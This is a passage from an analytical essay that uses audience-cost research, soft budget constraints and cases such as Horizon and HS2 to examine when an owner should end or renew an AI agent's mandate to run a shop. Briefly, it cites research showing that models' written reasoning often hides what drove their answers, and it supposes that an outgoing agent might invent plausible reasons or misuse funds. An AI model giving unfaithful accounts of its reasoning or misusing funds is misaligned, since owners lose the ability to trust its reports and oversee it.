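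Giving up the disputed territory has a price of its own, which the leader would pay even without having threatened anyone. The audience cost comes on top of that. If war is worth w to the leader and backing down at time t costs a(t), then a leader with no hope that the other side will yield backs down only if

w < −a(t).

This has the same form as the stopping rule for a renewal, G < −X, with the loss from exiting, X, growing over time. A leader who would have conceded a territory on the first day may prefer to fight for it on the thirtieth, though it is worth no more. An owner whose agent has promoted a launch every week since November could be in a similar position by January.

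*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used survey experiments to test whether the public penalizes a leader for making a threat and then backing down. In the main experiment, more than 1,000 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and others that the president had threatened to drive the invaders back. In both versions, the president sent no troops and the invader won. About a third of the first group disapproved of the president's handling of the situation, compared with about half of the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the gap can be attributed to the threat. The gap was wider when the president had escalated further before backing down.

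The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough to change a decision. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* points out that Tomz did not compare the penalty with the political cost of going to war, and reports two survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war. The same comparison matters at a renewal. An owner who cancels the second shop may look unreliable, but opening it and closing it six months later may make the owner look incompetent as well. The reputational damage from a failed opening belongs in G, and an owner who counts only the embarrassment of cancelling will continue too often.

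It is also unclear what audiences are punishing. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated disapproval of a leader's inconsistency from disapproval of the threat itself, and concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where audience costs played a secondary part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

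Snyder and Borghard acknowledge that this historical record may not include the worst penalties, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing will avoid bluffing. They also found that leaders almost always keep their threats loose enough to back out of. An agent told to stock a new shop may not be so cautious, and its owner could then face a penalty that experienced politicians take care to avoid.

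Shoppers may not react as voters do, but this evidence suggests that most onlookers will judge the cancellation mainly on its merits. If the first shop is empty, few of them will object when the owner drops the second. Unlike the people in Tomz's survey, the artists lost money because the owner's plans changed. They therefore have good reason to care about the inconsistency itself, and the owner may need them for the next venture.

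### Blaming the AI

An owner might hope to escape some blame by explaining that the AI made the announcement. Experiments on related questions have produced conflicting results. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people judged a brand less harshly when a harmful error was caused by an algorithm rather than a person, because they held the algorithm less responsible. This difference shrank or disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. Leo and Huh (2020), in *Who Gets the Blame for Service Failures?*, found that people blamed a robot less than a human worker for bad service, but blamed the company more.

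Both studies predate today's agents, and both tested errors rather than abandoned plans. If their results carry over, the excuse would work poorly for an agent like Luna, which has a name and interviews job applicants by phone. The German company tried a version of the excuse in court, arguing that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, but cited no survey or experiment.

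Timing probably matters as well. An owner who corrects the announcement the next morning can plausibly call it the agent's mistake, but one who leaves it on the website for two months appears to have agreed with it and then changed their mind. Blaming the agent also creates a problem for an owner who wants to keep it, because every supplier and artist then has reason to trust its future promises less.

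### Plans that other people have made

Some of the artists' losses will never lead to a lawsuit or a news story. One artist may have turned down a stall at a spring fair, and another may have hired an assistant. A café next door may have extended its opening hours. The owner may have no legal duty to any of them but still want to compensate those the agent encouraged. That compensation should then be included in X, as it was for employees with a moral claim to fair treatment. The café has a weaker claim than the artists because nobody asked it to do anything.

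These losses grow between the announcement and the review. A correction on the first day would cause almost no losses, since nobody has acted yet. Suppose that by January, 20 artists have each spent $1,500 on work they cannot sell elsewhere. A correction would then stop them from spending more but would not recover the $30,000. The owner may also struggle to find out who has relied on the announcement, because people who read it on a website have no reason to tell the shop their plans.

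The losses from a statement overlap, so counting each in full would exaggerate X. For example, if the owner pays the artists $30,000, they have less to sue for and less to complain about in public.

### Two announcements of the same launch

The agent could have announced the second shop in either of these ways:

- "Our second shop opens on March 1. Artists, start preparing your work now."
- "We plan to open a second shop on March 1. The owner will decide on January 15, after looking at sales in our first shop, and we will email everyone on our list the next day. Please don't spend money on this before then."

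After the first announcement, an owner who cancels on January 15, postpones to May or moves to a smaller site is breaking what looks like a promise to people whom the agent told to act on it. After the second, the owner can do any of these things without contradicting what the agent wrote, and an artist who bought materials in December would struggle to show reasonable reliance.

The second wording also changes what people expect, since an artist who has read about the January decision has less reason to count on March 1. *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, by Acharya and Grillo, models voters who compare what they get with a reference point. A leader who starts a confrontation can raise that point, making it more disappointing to voters if the leader backs down.

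The earlier example, in which G is equally likely to be anywhere from −$400,000 to +$600,000, can be used to estimate roughly how much the agent's choice of wording costs the owner. If the first wording raises the exit cost from zero to $30,000, the chance of stopping falls from 40% to 37%, and the average value of the review falls from $80,000 to $68,450, an average loss to the owner of $11,550.

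The conditional wording also has a drawback, because some artists will commit to another shop instead of waiting. That loss matters only if the second shop opens, while the $30,000 matters only if it doesn't. On these figures, the conditional wording is better as long as it lowers the opened shop's profit by less than about $19,600. If the best artists would all go elsewhere, the owner might reasonably choose the firm promise, provided they understand that it raises the exit cost.

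A vague announcement is a poor substitute for one that states its condition. Ambiguity lets political leaders retreat without openly breaking their word, but artists who read "opening soon" still have to guess whether to buy materials. Similarly, the "For now" in Andon Labs' promise to its workers doesn't tell them when the promise might end. The condition also has to be in the announcement itself. Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even though the correct policy was one click away.

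The agent's later messages can undo a well-worded condition. If it writes in December that it "can't wait to see everyone on March 1", some artists will reasonably conclude that the owner has already decided. They could conclude the same if they hear nothing after January 15, so the agent needs to send the promised email even if the owner has postponed the review.

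## Systems, knowledge and skills that only the agent can supply

Leases and announcements bind the owner to people outside the business. An agent that runs a shop for months also changes the business itself. It writes the ordering software and holds the only record of why the shop dropped a supplier, and the staff stop doing the work it has taken over. These changes can make the agent much more expensive to replace, though they add little to the cost of closing the shop.

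Some principals, such as hospitals and armies, cannot stop operating, so they can end an agent's mandate only by putting something else in its place. For them, most of the difficulty and expense of ending the mandate comes from replacing the agent.

Suppose a better agent would earn a shop an extra $1,500 a month until its three-year lease ends, and the cost of replacing the present agent grows by $3,000 for every month it works unsupervised. After six months, a replacement costs $18,000 and would earn an extra $45,000 over the rest of the lease. After twelve months, both figures are $36,000. After eighteen months, a replacement costs $54,000 and would earn an extra $27,000, so an owner who first considers replacing the agent then will keep the worse one. In a real shop, the cost would probably rise fastest in the first months and level off once the agent had set up most of what the shop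 needs.

### Software, accounts and data

An agent running a shop may soon write a program that reads the day's sales from the till and drafts the next order. Later it may add one for staff rotas and another for checking invoices, each relying on files that the earlier programs produce. The shop comes to depend on these programs without anyone deciding that it should. After six months, the owner has a dozen small programs that no person has read, and a stock file in which a "3" means that the goods went back but the supplier hasn't refunded them.

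If the agent registered the shop with 40 suppliers using the agent's own email address, password resets and sign-in codes go to that address. An owner who shuts the mailbox on the day the mandate ends may lock the shop out of its own orders.

To replace the agent, the owner needs a list of the programs and accounts, control of the passwords, and someone or something that understands the code well enough to change it safely. A careful owner will also run the old and new systems side by side for a while and pay for both.

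Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites an old rule of thumb that 60 to 80% of the lifetime cost of business software comes after initial development. By that rule, every $1,000 spent writing a program leads to another $1,500 to $4,000 for running, repairing and changing it. An agent can write the program for very little, so the owner sees the smaller cost first. The rule comes from software that people wrote, and agents may make repairs cheaper too. But Klotz warns that AI-written code could complicate the later work because someone has to check and govern it.

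Klotz also points out that a company can own its AI-written code and still depend on an outside AI service. The shop's ordering program might call a particular language model to interpret suppliers' emails. If the vendor withdraws that model, owning the code is not much help. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another.

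Some companies have switched models anyway. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists configuring coding agents and connecting them to a company's systems among the obstacles to leaving an American AI lab, but it also mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs handled only 23% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its users have chosen a tool that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than most. Changing the model is also one of the easier parts of replacing an agent, and Luna's shop has already done it.

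The experiment that comes closest to testing how well people can maintain an agent's code is *Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg and colleagues. It had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant, and others did so without one. New developers then extended the results without AI. They were slightly faster on the code written with AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring for owners, but the feature was small and a human developer had worked on every version. When an agent has written software alone for six months, it may be that no person has ever understood the code.

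### Reasons and promises that nobody wrote down

The order history may show that the shop pays 8% more than it needs to for candles, but not that the cheaper supplier delivered three weeks late before Christmas. A new agent that sees only the prices will go back to the cheaper supplier. Similarly, a line of code that looks redundant may be there because the shop once ordered everything twice when the card network failed, and removing it could let that happen again.

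Promises are harder to reconstruct, because the new agent can't look up a promise that only its recipient remembers. Suppose an agent makes five small promises a week, such as holding a shelf for an artist or accepting a late return, and records four of them. After six months it has made 130 promises, and 26 of them exist only in other people's memories. The owner will learn of these when someone complains. Some people may also claim promises the agent never made, and the owner will have no record to disprove them.

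A human manager who leaves takes their knowledge with them, but an agent's memory is usually a set of files that the owner can copy and give to its successor. This makes an agent's knowledge much easier to keep, but only if the owner can get the files. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that consumers who leave an AI system lose its tailored memory and have to teach the next one their preferences again, and that data portability rights and common formats would reduce this burden. A shop owner who hires an agent from a vendor could be in the same position and lose far more than a list of preferences.

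The files also contain only what the system saved. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how software agents constantly produce plans, notes and discarded versions of code, then change or overwrite many of them. A human team leaves similar gaps, but its members can often fill them from memory. If an agent overwrites the plan that explained a decision, the agent may no longer have the explanation either.

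Asking the outgoing agent for its reasons takes little effort and is worth doing, but the answers need checking. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the hint appeared in the model's written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may be more reliable. Still, an agent with no record of why it chose a supplier can easily produce a plausible reason, and the owner would struggle to tell it from the real one.

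An owner can therefore overestimate this dependence as well as underestimate it. Luna, for example, forgot its own staff handbook. An owner who keeps an agent in the belief that only it knows how the place works may be keeping it for knowledge it no longer has. Rehearsing a handover would show how much the owner actually depends on the agent.

### Skills that staff stop using

When an agent takes over the ordering, the people who used to do it unpack boxes instead. At first, any of them could easily take the work back. A year later, some have left, the prices and suppliers have changed, and newer workers have never placed an order. Nobody notices this loss of skill and knowledge while the agent is working.

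The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills when they use AI comes from four endoscopy centers in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during an examination, and they used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations done without the software. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and became less focused without it.

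That is a large drop, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients, and the centers did nearly twice as many examinations as before. The drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Perhaps the software made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the loss of skill is smaller than it looks.

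*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they gave it up, a difference chance could easily explain. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, also not a statistically significant change. These seven had gained well over a year of practice in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss.

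It is too early to say how much skill people lose by using this kind of software, because the studies include so few doctors and their results conflict. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but the survey did not measure actual skill loss.

Both colonoscopy studies probably understate the risk in a delegated business, because the doctors went on examining patients themselves, whereas staff whose agent places every order get no practice at ordering. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined earlier experiments on how skills fade and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed more than one standard deviation worse than at the end of their training. Most of those skills were newly learned, so someone who had ordered stock for ten years would presumably keep more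 of the skill.

New staff may never acquire the skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 developers completed tasks with a programming library they didn't know. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, that group scored about 50% and the others about 67%. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which cites the experiment in support of its own findings about programmers, the assisted group did not finish significantly faster, and the people who delegated the task to the AI scored lowest. A long mandate also delegates the whole task to the agent. The quiz came straight after a short session, so it measured what people had learned, not what they would remember a year later.

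*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts a slower version of the same problem, which it calls the "Missing Junior Loop". Beginners become experts by doing routine work, so if agents do that work, a company gets more done today but eventually runs short of people who can check the agents. The argument comes from an economic model, and the paper does not test it against data on real companies.

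How hard the agent is to replace depends partly on whether the owner can hire someone with the same skills. Plenty of people know how to order stock for a shop, so a new manager could be working within weeks, but someone who understands a hospital's custom software is much harder to find. It also depends on other employers, since an owner can hire experienced people only if someone still employs people to do that work.

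### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office has spent years trying to leave Fujitsu, which supplies Horizon, the till and accounting system in its roughly 11,500 branches. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, built the system, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 people on evidence from it. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the original version had not been "remotely robust", but accepted that the version then in use was much better.

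This report should have ended Fujitsu's mandate, but the Post Office extended the company's contract three times. In 2021, it extended the contract by a year, to March 2024, for £42.5 million. In 2023 it added another year for £36 million, and it later extended the contract again, to March 2026. Refusing would have meant closing the network, because branches could not have sold stamps or handled customers' banking without Fujitsu's Horizon system.

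The Post Office had tried to leave Fujitsu. In the 2010s it hired IBM to build a replacement for Horizon, but gave up and went back to Fujitsu. It then tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centers to Amazon's cloud, and abandoned that project in 2022 after spending about £31 million. Next it tried to build its own system, New Branch IT, but the estimated cost rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion and the launch slipped by years. By 2024, the Post Office was asking Fujitsu for an extension of up to five years, and Fujitsu, whose reputation had suffered badly, was reluctant to agree.

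Each extension lasted about a year, while a replacement took several years. Whenever the contract came up for renewal, the new system was not ready, so the Post Office had no real choice but to extend it. The important decision was whether to start a replacement early enough and finish it, but no renewal date forced anyone to make it.

### Six months at the Defense Department

The US Defense Department tried to leave a supplier much faster. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were running on its classified networks. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase them out. The same day, Defense Secretary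 Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

The department's leaders said that the supplier endangered national security, yet they planned to keep using Claude for up to half a year, evidently because they thought that switching it off that day would be worse. OpenAI almost immediately announced an agreement to supply its own models for classified work, so a lack of other suppliers can't explain the delay. Staff still had to find every system that used Claude, connect and approve another model, and check that the results were good enough. CBS News reported that a department memo in March set a 180-day limit and allowed exemptions for critical missions with no viable alternative.

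Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation of the company. The six months are therefore best read as the department's estimate, made during a political fight, of how long it needed, and not as evidence of how long a switch actually takes.

Fujitsu and Anthropic are companies that negotiate contracts, and each could refuse what its customer wanted. An agent usually has no contract of its own, and the owner can often copy the agent's files and dismiss it without its consent. If a vendor operates the agent, the vendor has the bargaining power instead. Dependence can build up without anyone planning it, so it is not evidence that a supplier or an agent set out to entrench itself.

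The time a replacement takes is the part of the Horizon case that best carries over to AI agents. Suppose an agent's mandate lasts six months and a handover takes nine. An owner who starts the handover on the renewal date has to renew the old agent twice before the new one can take over, however badly the old one has done. Horizon had been in branches for two decades before the extensions of the 2020s, but an agent can write a lot of software in six months, so its owner could end up in the Post Office's position, on a smaller scale, between one review and the next.

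### What a second agent can take over

Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether it will make such exits harder or easier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to become harder. In their account, companies that refuse to rely on AI lose to competitors that accept it. AI then runs operations too fast and complex for people to follow, so companies need still more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes prohibitively disruptive. They compare this to a power grid, which a society cannot shut down without enormous damage.

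Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of switching to fall towards zero in many cases. They argue that companies stay with an old accounting or payroll system mostly because leaving it is tedious. Someone has to move the records, update the payments and reconnect everything else. An agent can do this work, because it is easy to check whether the data arrived and the payment went through. It can convert the old records, test the connections and run both systems until the new one is stable. *The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further, claiming that companies can change providers instantly because they have invested almost nothing in any one agent. But that claim is about short-lived agents for narrow tasks, so it doesn't cover an agent that has run a shop for six months.

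The two sides mostly discuss different kinds of exit. Catalini and colleagues describe moving from one system to another, with an agent doing the work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a society that tries to do without AI. An owner might be able to switch systems easily but still find it impossible to do without AI.

| What the business depends on | Replacing the agent with another | Going back to people |
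|---|---|---|
| Code, data and connections | Mostly cheap, if the owner controls the accounts and files | Needs people who can understand and maintain the code |
| Reasons and promises on record | Cheap, once the new agent has the records | Slower, because people have to read them |
| Reasons and promises never recorded | Only by asking outsiders or repeating old mistakes | The same |
| Staff skills | Matter mainly for checking the new agent's work | Needs months of hiring and retraining |

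Catalini and colleagues make two exceptions to their argument. Switching stays expensive where a business depends on context it cannot export, or on other people who refuse to move. Reasons that nobody wrote down are an extreme case of such context. A second agent can convert a million stock records overnight, but those records won't show that the shop promised an artist the front window in May. The agent could ask every artist and supplier what they had been promised, which would recover some promises and invite some false claims.

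Easy switching between agents may even make returning to human work more expensive, because an owner who can replace a bad agent in a weekend has little reason to pay staff to stay in practice. This saving is sensible as long as some acceptable agent is always available. It fails if a fault affects all the available models at once, prices rise everywhere, or a regulator bans agents from that kind of work.

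Skills also matter when one agent replaces another, because someone has to judge whether the new one is doing the job properly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that human checking is the main constraint on the use of AI, and warns that AI systems checking each other may miss the same errors. Someone who has never placed a Christmas order can easily check that the stock file arrived intact, but not whether the new agent's first Christmas order is sensible.

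## Half-finished projects that are worth finishing but were not worth starting

Leases, promises and dependence on one agent keep an owner in a venture by attaching a penalty to leaving. A half-finished project can keep the owner there even when leaving carries no penalty, because finishing it has become worthwhile.

Suppose an agent that runs a shop starts fitting out a café next door. The work costs $100,000 before the agent's first renewal and another $100,000 after it, and the finished café will be worth $150,000. An owner who knew this at the start would refuse, because the project loses $50,000. But by the renewal, the first $100,000 has been spent. If a half-fitted café is worth nothing, stopping leaves the owner $100,000 worse off overall. The owner should therefore finish the café, because spending another $100,000 to gain $150,000 reduces the overall loss to $50,000.

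In the stopping rule, G is $50,000 and the exit cost X is zero. People also find it hard to abandon something nearly done, but an owner with no feelings about the café would make the same decision.

### The cost still to come

If stopping costs nothing and recovers nothing, a project is worth finishing whenever its finished value exceeds the remaining cost. The finished café therefore has to be worth more than $200,000 at the start, more than $100,000 halfway through, and more than $20,000 when $20,000 is left to spend.

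The news that would justify stopping therefore has to be worse at each renewal. Halfway through, the owner should stop only if the café's expected value has fallen by more than a third from $150,000. With $20,000 to go, it would have to fall by 87%. That last renewal is effectively compulsory, but it does little harm because only $20,000 is left to spend.

A half-fitted café may also have some resale value. If another business would pay $60,000 for the equipment, stopping leaves the owner $40,000 worse off, which is better than losing $50,000 by finishing. X in the stopping rule is then −$60,000. Standard ovens keep much of their value, while half-written software usually has none. If the owner instead has to pay to make the site safe, X is positive.

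The argument for finishing also assumes that the café will attract enough customers to justify spending the last $20,000. The owner may have only the agent's forecast of how many will come.

### Why a profit-seeking bank pays twice

A budget is soft when the spender can expect more money after it runs out. The Hungarian economist János Kornai wrote around 1980 about the soft budget constraints of socialist firms, which knew that the state would cover their losses. Most explanations of why the state did this were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a bank that cares only about profit can also end up giving more money to borrowers who have run out.

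In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for a loan of 1, which could stand for $100,000. The entrepreneur knows whether the project is good or bad, but the bank knows only what share of applicants have good ones. A good project finishes quickly and returns, say, 1.4. A bad project has earned nothing when the first loan runs out. A second loan of 1 would finish it, and it would then return 1.5. (The paper works in symbols, so these figures are only illustrations.)

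The bank takes all the money a project earns. The entrepreneur gets benefits that the bank cannot take, such as perks, experience and a better reputation. These benefits make applying worthwhile if the project will be finished, but an entrepreneur whose project the bank abandons would have been better off not applying.

The bank discovers that a project is bad only after making the first loan. It then loses 1 if it refuses a second loan but only 0.5 if it lends again, so it lends. Entrepreneurs with bad projects can predict this, so they apply.

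If 70% of applicants have good projects, the bank earns 0.4 on each of those and loses 0.5 on each of the others, so it gains 0.13 per applicant on average. If the entrepreneurs with bad projects stayed away, the gain would be 0.28, averaged over the same original pool. If only half of the applicants have good projects, the bank loses 0.05 per applicant on average, so it does better to lend to nobody, and even the good projects go unfunded.

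The bank would therefore gain from a rule against second loans if applicants believed it. Entrepreneurs with bad projects would stay away, and the bank would never have to enforce the rule. But if one of them applied anyway, the bank and the entrepreneur would both gain by ignoring the rule once the first loan was spent. Writing the rule into the contract does not help, because they can agree to change the contract.

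Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a lender that also counts the entrepreneur's benefits will refinance more readily, which softens the budget constraint further. The same applies to a shop owner who cares what happens to the staff.

### Splitting the money between lenders

If the first bank has only 1 to lend, a bad project must get its second loan from another bank. This makes refusal more credible because it affects how hard the first bank supervises the project. In the model, the return on a bad project depends on that effort, which the second bank cannot see.

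For example, suppose that a finished bad project sells for either 4 or nothing. More supervision by the first bank makes a sale more likely, but the cost of supervision rises with the square of the probability of a sale. A 75% chance of a sale costs 1.5 in supervision, and this is the best choice for a bank that keeps the whole price. Its expected return is the expected price of 3 minus the 1.5 spent on supervision, which leaves 1.5, as in the earlier example.

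A second bank that expects a 75% chance of a sale will want 1.33 from the sale price in return for lending 1. That leaves the first bank with 2.67, so it has less reason to supervise and would aim for only a 50% chance. The second bank foresees this and asks for 2. The first bank would then aim for 37.5%, so the second asks for 2.67. The first would then aim for 25%, so the second needs the entire 4, which leaves the first with no reason to supervise at all. No repayment terms work for both banks, so the second bank does not lend, and an entrepreneur with a bad project has no reason to apply.

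Splitting the money does not always have this effect. If the finished project is valuable enough, the second bank will lend even though supervision is weaker, and the budget stays soft. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler advantage of having several lenders, which is that a rescue is harder to arrange when more parties have to agree to it.

Splitting a project's cost does not help if one of the funders cannot refuse to pay. *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, describes a nuclear power station with an estimated construction cost of £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion. If the cost reaches the top of that range, private investors will have to contribute only an extra £30 million. Electricity consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and a further £12 billion over the station's 60-year life.

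### Refusal also stops slow but good projects

A lender that never makes a second loan will also lose some of its best projects. Suppose entrepreneurs with good projects can choose between the quick one, which costs 1 and returns 1.4, and a slow one, which costs 2 and returns 3.5. When the first loan runs out, the lender can't tell a slow project from a bad one. It would abandon both, so these entrepreneurs choose the quick project.

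If 90% of applicants have good projects, lenders that refuse second loans earn an average of 0.36 per applicant, while lenders that grant them earn 1.30, even though they also fund the bad projects. With these figures and the bad project's return fixed at 1.5, refusing earns more only if fewer than about 31% of applicants have good projects.

Either policy can sustain itself. If lenders expect every unfinished project to be bad, the better entrepreneurs avoid slow projects, and the expectation comes true. Dewatripont and Maskin suggested this might help explain why British and American companies seemed more short-termist than German and Japanese ones, though they called their model "highly stylized".

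If an owner never funds a second stage, an agent has reason to propose only projects it can finish with its first budget. A shop may lose very little as a result, but an agent doing scientific research might have to give up its most valuable projects.

### Finishing the project with a different agent

The bank in the model may need the entrepreneur to complete the project, but a shop owner can have a different agent finish the café. If switching agents costs $5,000 and abandoning the café would cost $50,000, a threat to replace the agent is much more credible than a threat to abandon the café. The threat works only if the agent's choices respond to the prospect of replacement and the owner has kept switching cheap.

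Neither threat prevents honest mistakes. An agent that expects the café to cost $100,000 will propose it whatever the owner has said about second payments. At most, such a threat might make the agent check its estimate more carefully.

Better information can make a budget softer. Spiegel's *Corporate Finance* lecture slides explain a 2005 model by Bergemann and Hege in which an entrepreneur can either invest the funder's money or pocket it. Suppose that a project has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound project succeeds 60% of the time when the money is invested, and that another payment is worthwhile if the project is at least 40% likely to be sound. If the entrepreneur invests the money and the project fails, that likelihood falls to 29%, so the funder stops. But if the funder sees the entrepreneur pocket the money, the funder has learned nothing about the project, so the likelihood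 is still 50% and the funder pays again.

A funder that cannot see where the money went will assume the entrepreneur invested it, and so will stop funding after a failure. This makes pocketing the money less attractive. But the result depends on the funder having no other way to punish the entrepreneur. An owner can replace an agent caught misusing money, so this model is not a good reason to stop checking the accounts.

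### Four correct renewals and a large loss

The café needed only one extra payment. Suppose instead that an agent is building custom software that will be worth $500,000 when finished and nothing before that. Stopping costs nothing. The agent spends $200,000 between renewals, and at each renewal it reports its best estimate of the remaining cost.

| Decision | Spent so far | Estimated cost to finish | Gain from continuing | Expected result of the whole project |
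|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| First renewal | $200,000 | $420,000 | $80,000 | −$120,000 |
| Second renewal | $400,000 | $440,000 | $60,000 | −$340,000 |
| Third renewal | $600,000 | $460,000 | $40,000 | −$560,000 |
| Fourth renewal | $800,000 | $480,000 | $20,000 | −$780,000 |

The agent has been discovering new work slightly faster than it finishes existing work. If each estimate is the best available at the time, the owner is right to continue every time, but will have paid $1,280,000 for software worth $500,000 if the last estimate proves correct.

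The owner can avoid most of this loss only by distrusting the estimates. At the first renewal, the agent should have had $200,000 of work left, but it reports $420,000, so its original estimate was $220,000 too low. An owner who expects another error of that size should expect finishing to cost $640,000, and should therefore stop and accept a loss of $200,000. The $200,000 is sunk, but it bought no progress, which is a reason to doubt the next estimate.

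The first error could have been a one-off. Perhaps the shop's old stock records turned out to be unusable and the agent had to rebuild them. In that case, an owner who stops gives up a gain of $80,000. By the third renewal, the agent has made the same error three times, and a one-off explanation is much harder to believe.

### High Speed Two

Britain's High Speed Two railway, or HS2, has gone through a similar series of decisions. Phase One was to run from London to Birmingham, and Phase Two was to extend the line to Manchester and Leeds. In 2019, before approving the main construction work, the prime minister asked Douglas Oakervee to review the project. Oakervee, an engineer, had once chaired HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the line.

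The Department for Transport's *Oakervee Review*, published in February 2020, put the cost of the HS2 railway so far at about £9 billion. Cancelling it would cost a further £2.5 billion to £3.6 billion, but selling land and property might recover £2 billion to £3 billion. The direct cost of stopping was therefore at most about £1.6 billion, compared with a net cost of £62 billion to £69 billion for going ahead with the full network.

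Oakervee strongly advised against cancelling. He thought that the country needed the extra rail capacity, that no alternative was ready, and that cancelling would seriously damage the construction industry. He also concluded that Phase One would not be value for money without Phase Two. His deputy, Lord Berkeley, was the only panel member who did not confirm support for the report's approach.

The government gave the railway the go-ahead. The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase One Notice-to-Proceed* (2020) put the expected benefits at £1.20 for each £1 spent on Phase One, or £1.50 for the full network. It rated Phase One as "low" value for money and the full network as "low to medium", but still concluded that the railway offered taxpayers value "under all but the most extreme scenarios". According to the Institute for Government, the expected benefits had already fallen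 from an initial £2.40 per £1 to about £1.30 as costs rose, which gave reason for doubt.

In 2023, the UK government cancelled Phase Two of the HS2 rail line but continued with Phase One. The Department for Transport's *Continuing investment in HS2 Phase 1* (2023) compared finishing Phase One with stopping immediately. It left out the money already spent and counted the avoided cost of cancellation as a saving from continuing. In May 2026, the government used the same method and again decided to finish.

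| Decision | Estimated total cost of Phase One (2019 prices) | Already spent | Estimated cost of cancelling | Benefits per £1 of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £35–45 billion | about £9 billion | £2.5–3.6 billion | £1.20 |
| 2023 | £45–54 billion | £24.6 billion | about £11 billion | £1.10–£1.80 |
| 2026 | £70.9–82.2 billion | £40.9 billion | £33–58 billion | £1.50–£6.40 |

The 2020 figures for spending and cancellation cover both phases, and the last two rows use different price bases for those columns. Most of the later figures come from the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), which did not audit the calculations behind them.

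By 2026, HS2 Ltd still had £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion to spend. That is roughly £35 billion to £46 billion in 2019 prices, almost exactly what the government in 2020 had expected the whole of Phase One to cost. As with the software, years of spending had barely reduced the estimated cost to finish. HS2 Ltd attributes 32% of the cost increase since 2020 to underestimation, 23% to inefficient work, 11% to necessary work missing from the original plans, and the rest to inflation.

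If the government had known the current costs in 2020, the expected benefits would have been only 30p to 40p per £1, according to the Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026). A little over half of the total cost remained to be spent in 2026, so each further £1 would buy perhaps 50p to 75p of benefits, by a crude calculation that ignores discounting and treats fares very roughly. If this is about right, the shrinking cost to finish was not enough to justify continuing until the cost of cancelling was also counted.

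### What it would cost to cancel the railway

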